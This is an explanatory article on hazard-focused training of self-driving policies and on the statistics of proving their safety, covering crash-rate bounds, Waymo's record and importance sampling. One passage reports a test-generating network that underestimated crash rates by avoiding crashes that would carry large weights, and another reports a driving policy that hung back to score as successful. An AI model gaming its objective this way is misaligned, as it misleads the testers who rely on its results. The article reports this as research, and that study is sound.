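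Across six reinforcement learning algorithms, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in an average of 28.9% of scenes with its attacks, compared with 37.4% for policies trained only on unaltered recordings. The average crash rate was also 22% to 30% lower against three types of attack that ADV-0 had not used in training.

Policies trained with ADV-0 also did better in hazards recorded in real traffic. In scenes selected for signs of danger, such as a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, they had near misses in 63% of cases, compared with 90% for policies trained on unaltered recordings.

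Attacks can also be too strong. When τ was so low that the program nearly always chose the worst path, the learner ended up driving less well, probably because it couldn't yet handle the attacks.

The paper gives a theoretical guarantee for real traffic, but it is too loose to be useful. It states that

reward in real traffic ≥ reward under attack - (√2 × γ × V / (1 - γ)) × √D

where γ is the discount factor, V is the largest possible value of a state, and D measures how far the attacking traffic differs from the original traffic model (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence). If γ is 0.99, the term in front of √D is 140V. Once D exceeds about 0.00005, the guaranteed loss is larger than V itself, so the bound is informative only for an attacker that hardly differs from ordinary traffic. The case for ADV-0 therefore depends on the experiments.

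### Rebuilding real failures

A policy that drives from camera images needs images of hazards to train on. *World Engine* describes a system of the same name that builds a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene where the policy failed, using the recorded images. It uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small coloured blobs, and a program can render the scene from places where the recording car never drove. A second model generates new paths for the surrounding traffic, so one recorded cut-in can become hundreds of variations.

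The policy then trains by reinforcement learning, with rewards for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and driving smoothly. To protect its ordinary driving, the training penalizes departures from the original policy's actions and includes some ordinary recorded driving in the data.

Li, Chen and colleagues compared several kinds of further training. In the table, the policy succeeds in a hard scene if it drives for four seconds without hitting anything or leaving the road. The score for common scenes is based only on the paths the policy plans on recordings, without it driving.

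| Further training on | Score, common scenes | Success, hard scenes | Progress, hard scenes | Overall score, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original policy) | 85.6 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Recorded common scenes | 87.7 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Recorded hard scenes | 88.5 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| Synthetic replays of hard scenes | 82.6 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Hard scenes in which the policy drives | 88.5 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
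| The same, with generated traffic | 89.0 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The full method cut failures in hard scenes by more than half, from 26.3% to 11.1%. The choice of test scenes can't explain much of this gain. Li, Chen and colleagues chose scenes where baseline models tend to fail, which could make almost any new policy look better, but further training on recorded scenes, whether common or hard, never raised the success rate by more than one percentage point.

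Training on synthetic replays raised success by more than 13 points, but it reduced progress by 30% and lowered the score in common scenes by 3 points. The policy probably learned to hang back, which is an easy way to survive for four seconds. In the last two rows, adding generated traffic had a similar but milder effect, raising success by 11 points and reducing progress by 16%.

The method can't rebuild a hazard that no car has recorded. The rendered images also get less accurate as the policy drives further from the recorded path, so they may be worst during a hard swerve, when accuracy matters most.

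### Near misses and the seesaw

Liu and Feng argued that crash data alone are not enough to make a car safer. Researchers from Michigan and Tsinghua later combined simulated crashes with near misses in *Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning* (Nature Communications, 2026).

Near misses were also about a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, so a crash-only dataset would leave out 99.9% of the critical events. The 100-Car study found only about 11 near-crashes for each crash. The simulation presumably used a much broader definition of a near miss, and many of its near misses may have been mild.

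The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance, demonstrated at Mcity, its closed test track for automated vehicles. If that refers to the crash rate, the trained vehicle crashed a tenth as often as before. But the university doesn't specify the measure or the baseline in its account, and in one place it gives the figure as "up to 90%", so the result is hard to compare with the others here.

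*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) reported that collision rates fell over 15 rounds of training, measured against the most aggressive version of its simulated traffic. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) uses unsafe plans that closely resemble the expert's as examples of what to avoid. It reports better driving in difficult scenes with no loss in routine ones.

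The Michigan and Tsinghua study was partly a response to what Liu calls the *seesaw problem*. Engineers find a failure and train the policy on simulated variations of it, but later another side of the same problem or an entirely new one appears. This can happen because the same network weights control the policy's behaviour in every situation. For example, a policy that has trained heavily on cut-ins may start to brake whenever a neighbouring car drifts toward the lane marking, which can cause a rear-end collision.

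Liu changes the training data rather than the network, because designing a new network is slow and expensive. A larger network might also help. Li, Chen and colleagues found that repeated rounds of further training tended to destabilise their policy, and they suspect that its 58 million parameters were too few to learn new corrections without disrupting what it had already learned. They validated only a single round. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of such methods, most work uses a fixed dataset in a single stage, so most studies would not detect new training disrupting earlier learning after several rounds.

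### Do the gains carry over to ordinary traffic?

Three of these projects measured collisions in both difficult and more ordinary scenes. The Huawei rows come from a second experiment in *World Engine*, which applied the method to a production driving system trained on 80,000 hours of real driving.

| Method | Compared with | Fewer collisions, difficult scenes | Fewer collisions, ordinary scenes |
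|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE-RL | SAC | 70% | 58% |
| SAGE-RL | FNI-RL | 54% | 29% |
| ADV-0 | Training on unaltered recordings | 23% | 24% |
| World Engine, Huawei: moving road users | The same system before further training | 16–46% | 13% |
| World Engine, Huawei: fixed objects | The same system before further training | – | 20% |

Collisions in ordinary scenes did not increase in any of the comparisons. ADV-0's gain carried over in full, and the policies trained with it also covered more of their routes in unaltered traffic, 74% against 69%. But the type of attack mattered, since policies trained against a simple rule-based attacker crashed in 20.1% of unaltered scenes, hardly better than the 20.9% for policies trained without attacks.

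SAC collided in 21% of the unaltered Waymo test scenes and SAGE-RL in 8.8%, even though each scene was a short piece of recorded traffic. Policies that crash this often still have a lot of basic driving to learn, and practice with hazards may teach them some of it. A policy that crashes once in a million miles would not necessarily improve by the same percentage.

Huawei's system was much better to begin with, which makes its results more relevant to real cars. But even its 10,986 common test cases included no uneventful cruising. In about 200 kilometres of driving in Shanghai, the original system needed one safety intervention and the new one needed none. If both systems actually needed one intervention per 200 kilometres on average, a drive of that length would still have none 37% of the time.

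The measured losses were mostly in speed and progress. SAGE-RL drove about 5% slower than SAC in the ordinary test scenes. Applying ADV-0 to two existing motion planners cut their crash rates under attack by about a quarter, but the paper reports that the planners gave up some efficiency in exchange. None of these papers reports how often its policy braked hard with nothing in the way. This is the error that extra training on hazards seems most likely to cause, and a collision count would miss it unless another car hit the learner from behind.

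## How rarity limits safety evaluation

When this kind of training works, the policy crashes less often. A tester who wants to show that the policy is safe then has only a few crashes to reason from, or none.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy completes n independent test drives without a crash. If it really crashes in a share p of drives, the probability of such a clean record is (1 - p)ⁿ. To find the highest crash rate that is still plausible, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

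(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(-np), and e^(-3) is almost exactly 0.05. So np is about 3, and with 95% confidence the crash rate is at most

p ≈ 3/n

If a policy finishes n drives without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Cai and colleagues tested each trained policy on 50 drives, so even a policy that finished all 50 without a crash could have had a true crash rate of nearly 6%, or one drive in 17. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 drives without a crash. With one crash, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3.

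The drives have to be independent, and the policy has to stay the same. Fifty drives past the same parked lorry are closer to one test than to fifty. If an engineer fixes a fault after a crash, they can't count the old version's crash-free drives as evidence for the new one unless there is good reason to think the fix changed nothing else.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. In 2016, no developer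 had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

The distance a fleet has to drive depends on what the tester counts. Driverless Future, a website, argues that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, which raises the distance to 291 million miles. One crash can kill several people, so deaths aren't independent events. Waymo explains that the United States has 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so a vehicle is in a crash 3.3 times per million miles. A fleet's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Counting vehicles instead of crashes would also raise the human rate for fatal crashes, which would shorten the distance a fleet has to drive.

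Proving that a fleet is somewhat safer than people takes much longer than ruling out that it is worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. The formula

miles = z² × (fleet's death rate) / (difference from the human rate)²

gives the same answer with z = 1.645, a fleet rate of 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles and a difference of 0.22. About 43 people would die over that distance. Even then, a fleet that really was 20% safer would pass the test only about half the time, because luck is as likely to raise its count as to lower it.

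*Automated Driving System Safety* criticises such estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes limits for records with zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism matters little when 43 deaths are expected, but a great deal for a much safer fleet. At a tenth of the human death rate, the expected number of deaths in 275 million miles would be 0.3, and there would be a 74% chance of seeing none.

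In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list argues that it is more realistic to ask how far driving raises developers' existing confidence. For example, engineers might be 90% sure that their fleet's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and assign the remaining 10% to its being twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule raises their confidence from 90% to nearly 99%. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 89%. The starting figure has to come from other evidence, such as simulation.

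### The driverless record by late 2026

Driverless cars have since covered nearly the distance that looked out of reach in 2016. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June. It reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death.

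Waymo's safety data page gives more detail on the first 170.7 million miles, up to December 2025. The human crash rates come from police reports in the same areas, and Waymo adjusted them to match where its cars drive. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, because about a third of them are never reported to police. The table converts the published rates to approximate crash counts.

| Outcome | Human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
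|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 666 | 122 | -82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 278 | 48 | -83% |
| Serious injury or death | 38 | 3 | -92% |
| Death, at the national average rate | 2 | Not reported separately | – |

Although three crashes is a small number, chance can't explain the difference from the human figure of 38. With three crashes observed, the 95% upper limit is about 7.8, a fifth of the human figure.

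A crash-free record in a single city can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles or Austin, a 100% reduction from the human rate in both cities. In Los Angeles it had driven 37.9 million miles, so the rule of three puts its rate below 0.08 per million miles, about half the human rate of 0.15. In Austin it had driven only 10.7 million miles, which gives an upper limit of 0.28. That is above the human rate of 0.18 there, so the Austin record doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

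Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies had to report even minor crashes that human drivers usually don't report, so the researchers read each report and judged whether an ordinary driver would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. The judgement is subjective, and the mileage data came from Waymo.

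IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) bases its comparison on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. With that many crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from 59% to 75% because of chance alone. Teoh and colleagues also found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, which is some evidence that Waymo's cars don't often brake needlessly.

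The data show that this fleet has had fewer injury crashes and fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on surface streets in these areas, but not whether it causes fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports up to December 2024, but 50 million miles without one are still consistent with a rate as high as 6 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national average. The 270 million miles driven by June 2026 are close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation assumes that nobody died, and Waymo reports deaths only together with serious injuries. Waymo explains on its data page that it hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately.

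For other companies, outsiders can't calculate crash rates at all, because, as IIHS points out, those companies don't publish their driverless mileage.

A fleet's record also combines many versions of its software. If a new version were judged only on its own miles, it would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash (3 divided by 0.22 per million) to show that it was no worse than human drivers. At nearly 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, that would take less than a month. The same test for deaths would take well over a year, and engineers will probably have replaced the software by then.

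Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't "simply drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars (abstract reprinted in Schneier, *AI vs. Human Drivers*). Their conclusion still holds, since most of Waymo's evidence comes from a service that was already carrying passengers.

### How many crashes a precise estimate needs

A tester who wants to know whether one version is better than another needs an estimate of the crash rate, not just an upper limit. If n tests produce k crashes, the estimate is k/n. For a small crash rate p, its standard deviation is about √(p/n), and the margin of error is z times that, where z depends on the confidence level. Dividing by p gives the margin as a fraction of the rate itself:

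h = z / √(np)

Solving for n gives the number of tests:

n ≈ z² / (p × h²)

Feng and colleagues simulated drives of 400 metres on a two-lane highway, where their test car crashed with probability 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per drive. They wanted a margin of 30% (h = 0.3) at 90% confidence (z = 1.645), so

n ≈ 2.706 / (1.58 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.09) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁸

That is 190 million drives, or about 47 million miles.

The formula also gives the expected number of crashes needed for this precision, np = z²/h², which is about 30 here however rare crashes are. A policy that crashes a tenth as often therefore needs ten times as many tests. Narrowing the margin from 30% to 15% raises the number of crashes needed to about 120.

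### What the deviation ratio saves

The deviation ratio needs far less driving because it counts something common. In the earlier example, a learner drove for 10,000 steps, met 400 labelled states and deviated from the expert in 60 of them. At ten steps a second, that is 17 minutes of driving. If the states are independent, the 95% margin on the 15% ratio is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. In 17 minutes at city speeds, an average American driver would have about one chance in 60,000 of a crash.

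The states aren't independent, though, because a learner tends to repeat the same error throughout a long manoeuvre. If the 400 states come from 40 events of ten nearly identical steps each, the tester effectively has 40 observations. The margin then grows to about 11 points, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 4% to 26%.

Most real cases will fall between these extremes. If m is the number of steps per event and ρ is the correlation between steps in the same event, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m - 1)ρ). With ten steps and a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 8 points. A tester can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole events, or preferably whole drives, when calculating the margin.

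Comparing learners takes even more data. A tester needs about 680 independent events per learner to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ratio of 15% from one of 10%. At the rate in the example, that is still only a few hours of driving.

The saving comes at a price, because the ratio is only one factor in a crash rate:

crashes per mile = (labelled events per mile) × (share with a deviation) × (chance that a deviation ends in a crash) + (all other crashes per mile)

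The same deviation ratio can correspond to very different crash rates. Suppose a labelled event occurs once per mile and the learner deviates in 15% of these events. The deviations cause 1.5 crashes per million miles if one in 100,000 ends in a crash, and 150 if one in 1,000 does.

Measuring the missing factor, the chance that a deviation leads to a crash, takes as many miles as counting crashes directly, because both require observing the same rare crashes. If the chance is one in 100,000, estimating it to within 30% requires 30 crashes, which means 3 million deviations, 20 million labelled events and 20 million miles.

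A simulator can shorten testing by starting each test just before a labelled event. If each test lasts five seconds, 20 million tests take about a twenty-fourth of the time needed to drive 20 million miles at 30 miles per hour. But the tester still has to know how often such events occur in traffic, and the result leaves out every crash that begins in an unlabelled state or without a deviation.

### Making rare events common, then correcting for it

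*Importance sampling* saves much more. The tester makes dangerous situations common in the simulator, then weights each result by how likely the situation is in normal traffic. The estimate is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ (1 if drive i ends in a crash, otherwise 0) × P(i)/q(i)

where P(i) is the probability of drive i in normal traffic and q(i) its probability in the test.

For example, suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one in 10,000 drives, and the learner crashes in a tenth of those drives and in no others. The true crash rate is then one in 100,000, and estimating it to within 30% by ordinary testing takes about 3 million drives.

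The tester instead makes the car ahead brake hard in half of all drives. Each of those drives gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 drives there are about 500 hard brakes and 50 crashes, and the estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001

which is the correct rate. The same precision now takes about 570 drives.

The method goes wrong when the tester is wrong about which drives are dangerous. Suppose the learner also crashes in one in 100,000 of the drives where nobody brakes hard, which doubles its true crash rate. About 285 of the 570 drives are of this kind, so there is a 99.7% chance that none of them ends in a crash. The tester then reports about half the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. In the remaining 0.3% of cases, one such crash, which has a weight of 2, makes the estimate about 175 times too high, and these rare overestimates keep the method correct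 on average.

A good test distribution has to cover every kind of crash, roughly in proportion to how often each occurs in normal traffic. The ideal one contains only crashes, in exactly those proportions. A tester can't construct it without already knowing the crash rate, but can get closer to it step by step.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) did this with the *cross-entropy method* in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*. They simulated a batch of drives in normal highway traffic, picked out the most dangerous few per cent by shortest time to collision, and shifted the traffic settings toward the ones that had produced those drives. They then repeated the process with the new settings. The settings included the other cars' starting positions, speeds and driver behaviour.

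The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation, with larger gains for rarer events. Even a twentyfold reduction from 190 million drives leaves almost 10 million.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Longer drives with more cars make importance sampling harder. The weight of a drive is the product of a ratio for every manoeuvre in it. If a drive contains 100 manoeuvres and each ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1, the product can be anywhere from 0.00003 to 14,000. The estimate then depends mostly on the few drives with very large weights.

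Feng and colleagues avoid this by having the other cars follow a model of normal driving, except that only one of them may do something dangerous, at a few chosen moments. For the rest of the cars, and at all other moments, the ratio is exactly 1 and doesn't affect the weight.

A neural network learns when to intervene. At each critical moment, a formula based on the chance of an imminent crash picks the most threatening car and its most threatening manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The network outputs the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the car carries out this manoeuvre. The car's other manoeuvres share the remaining probability in their normal proportions. The simulator records both probabilities, so it can calculate the weight of the drive afterwards.

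The network's reward for a drive is

reward = -(1 if there is a crash, otherwise 0) × W₁ × W₂

W₁ is the weight that the drive would have under the network being trained, and W₂ is its weight under the policy that generated the training data. The average reward over many drives is the negative of the part of the estimate's variance that the network can change. The network therefore increases its reward by making likely crashes common in the test, which gives them small weights.

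Under this reward, a drive without a crash scores zero, the best possible result. A network that generates its own training data can therefore raise its score by avoiding crashes that would have large weights, and the tester never sees those crashes. When Feng and colleagues trained a network this way, it underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by generating all the training data with a fixed policy that chooses the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

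Almost every step of the training data is uninformative. In principle, a state is uncritical if nothing the other cars do there changes the chance of a crash. *Dense* reinforcement learning removes such states from the training data and joins the rest, which makes the gradient far less noisy. In one simulated crash, a car cut in and forced the test car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car changed lanes into the test car. Removing the 28 uncritical steps between the two manoeuvres makes them adjacent in the data, so the network can more easily learn that the first led to the second.

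In the earlier experiment, which rewarded a network only for causing crashes, this removed 99.3% of all steps, including every step in 80.5% of drives.

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made the test car crash in about one drive in 300, some 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic. After weighting, the crash rate agreed with that of ordinary simulation, and reaching the 30% margin took an average of 91,000 drives instead of 190 million, about 2,100 times fewer. Uneven crash weights still raised the number of drives needed about tenfold, since about 9,400 would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight.

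The saving was similar in most other settings:

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Tests with trained traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

These counts don't include the simulated driving used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. But the network also reduced the driving needed to test a second policy by a factor of about a thousand without retraining, so a tester can train it once and use it for many policies.

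Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two closed tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the 30% margin after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary testing. The team had simplified the traffic model to make the track tests practical, so the results demonstrate the method better than they measure the car's safety. The car received the other vehicles' positions by radio, so the tests didn't check whether its cameras and laser sensors would have detected them.

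### Is the simulated traffic realistic?

Importance sampling estimates the crash rate in the traffic model, and the main objection to all such estimates is that real traffic may differ from the model. If drivers brake hard in one drive in 3,000 in reality but in only one in 10,000 in the model, the estimated crash rate in the earlier example is less than a third of the true value. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their estimate is meaningful only if researchers can learn normal traffic behaviour from data.

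Learning how drivers behave in dangerous moments is difficult because recordings contain so few of them. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, trained a network called NeuralNDE to imitate drivers at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Imitation alone reproduced ordinary driving well but made cars crash far too often, so they added a second network. When the first network predicts a collision in the next step, the simulator lets it happen with a set probability, and otherwise the second network moves the cars apart.

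They tuned that probability by running the simulation, comparing its crash rate with the real one, and rescaling:

new probability = old probability × (real crash rate) / (simulated crash rate)

They then adjusted it separately for each crash type so that the mix of rear-end, sideswipe and other crashes would match police records from 2016 to 2020.

In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout. The tuning was designed to produce this match, so the better evidence is in quantities that Yan, Zou and colleagues didn't tune directly. The simulation also came close to reality on crash severity, the distance between cars, and the time between one car leaving a spot and another entering it. It reproduced speeds and yielding at the entrances more accurately than SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator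 with hand-written rules.

The roundabout suited this method because its crash rate, about 195 per million miles, was the fourth highest in Michigan and roughly a hundred times the national average. Most stretches of road have too few crashes to tune a model against, so a tester simulating them has to assume that drivers there make mistakes similar to those made at the roundabout. Even this roundabout would provide very little data on fatal crashes.

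Real drivers may also treat a driverless car differently from other cars, for instance by cutting in because they expect it to yield. Yan, Zou and colleagues note that their model might need further work to account for this. Feng and colleagues used an earlier traffic model in their tests and varied only the road layout and other vehicles' behaviour, leaving weather and road surfaces for later work.

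Crash records from driverless fleets now make it possible to check such models. Waymo could run its own software in simulated traffic from the cities it serves and compare the number of injury crashes predicted with the roughly 122 in its record up to December 2025. A large mismatch would show that the model was wrong. A close match would support the model's estimates for injuries, but it would give much less support to its estimates for deaths, because deaths may depend on rarer behaviour, such as extreme speeding, that the model could still have wrong.
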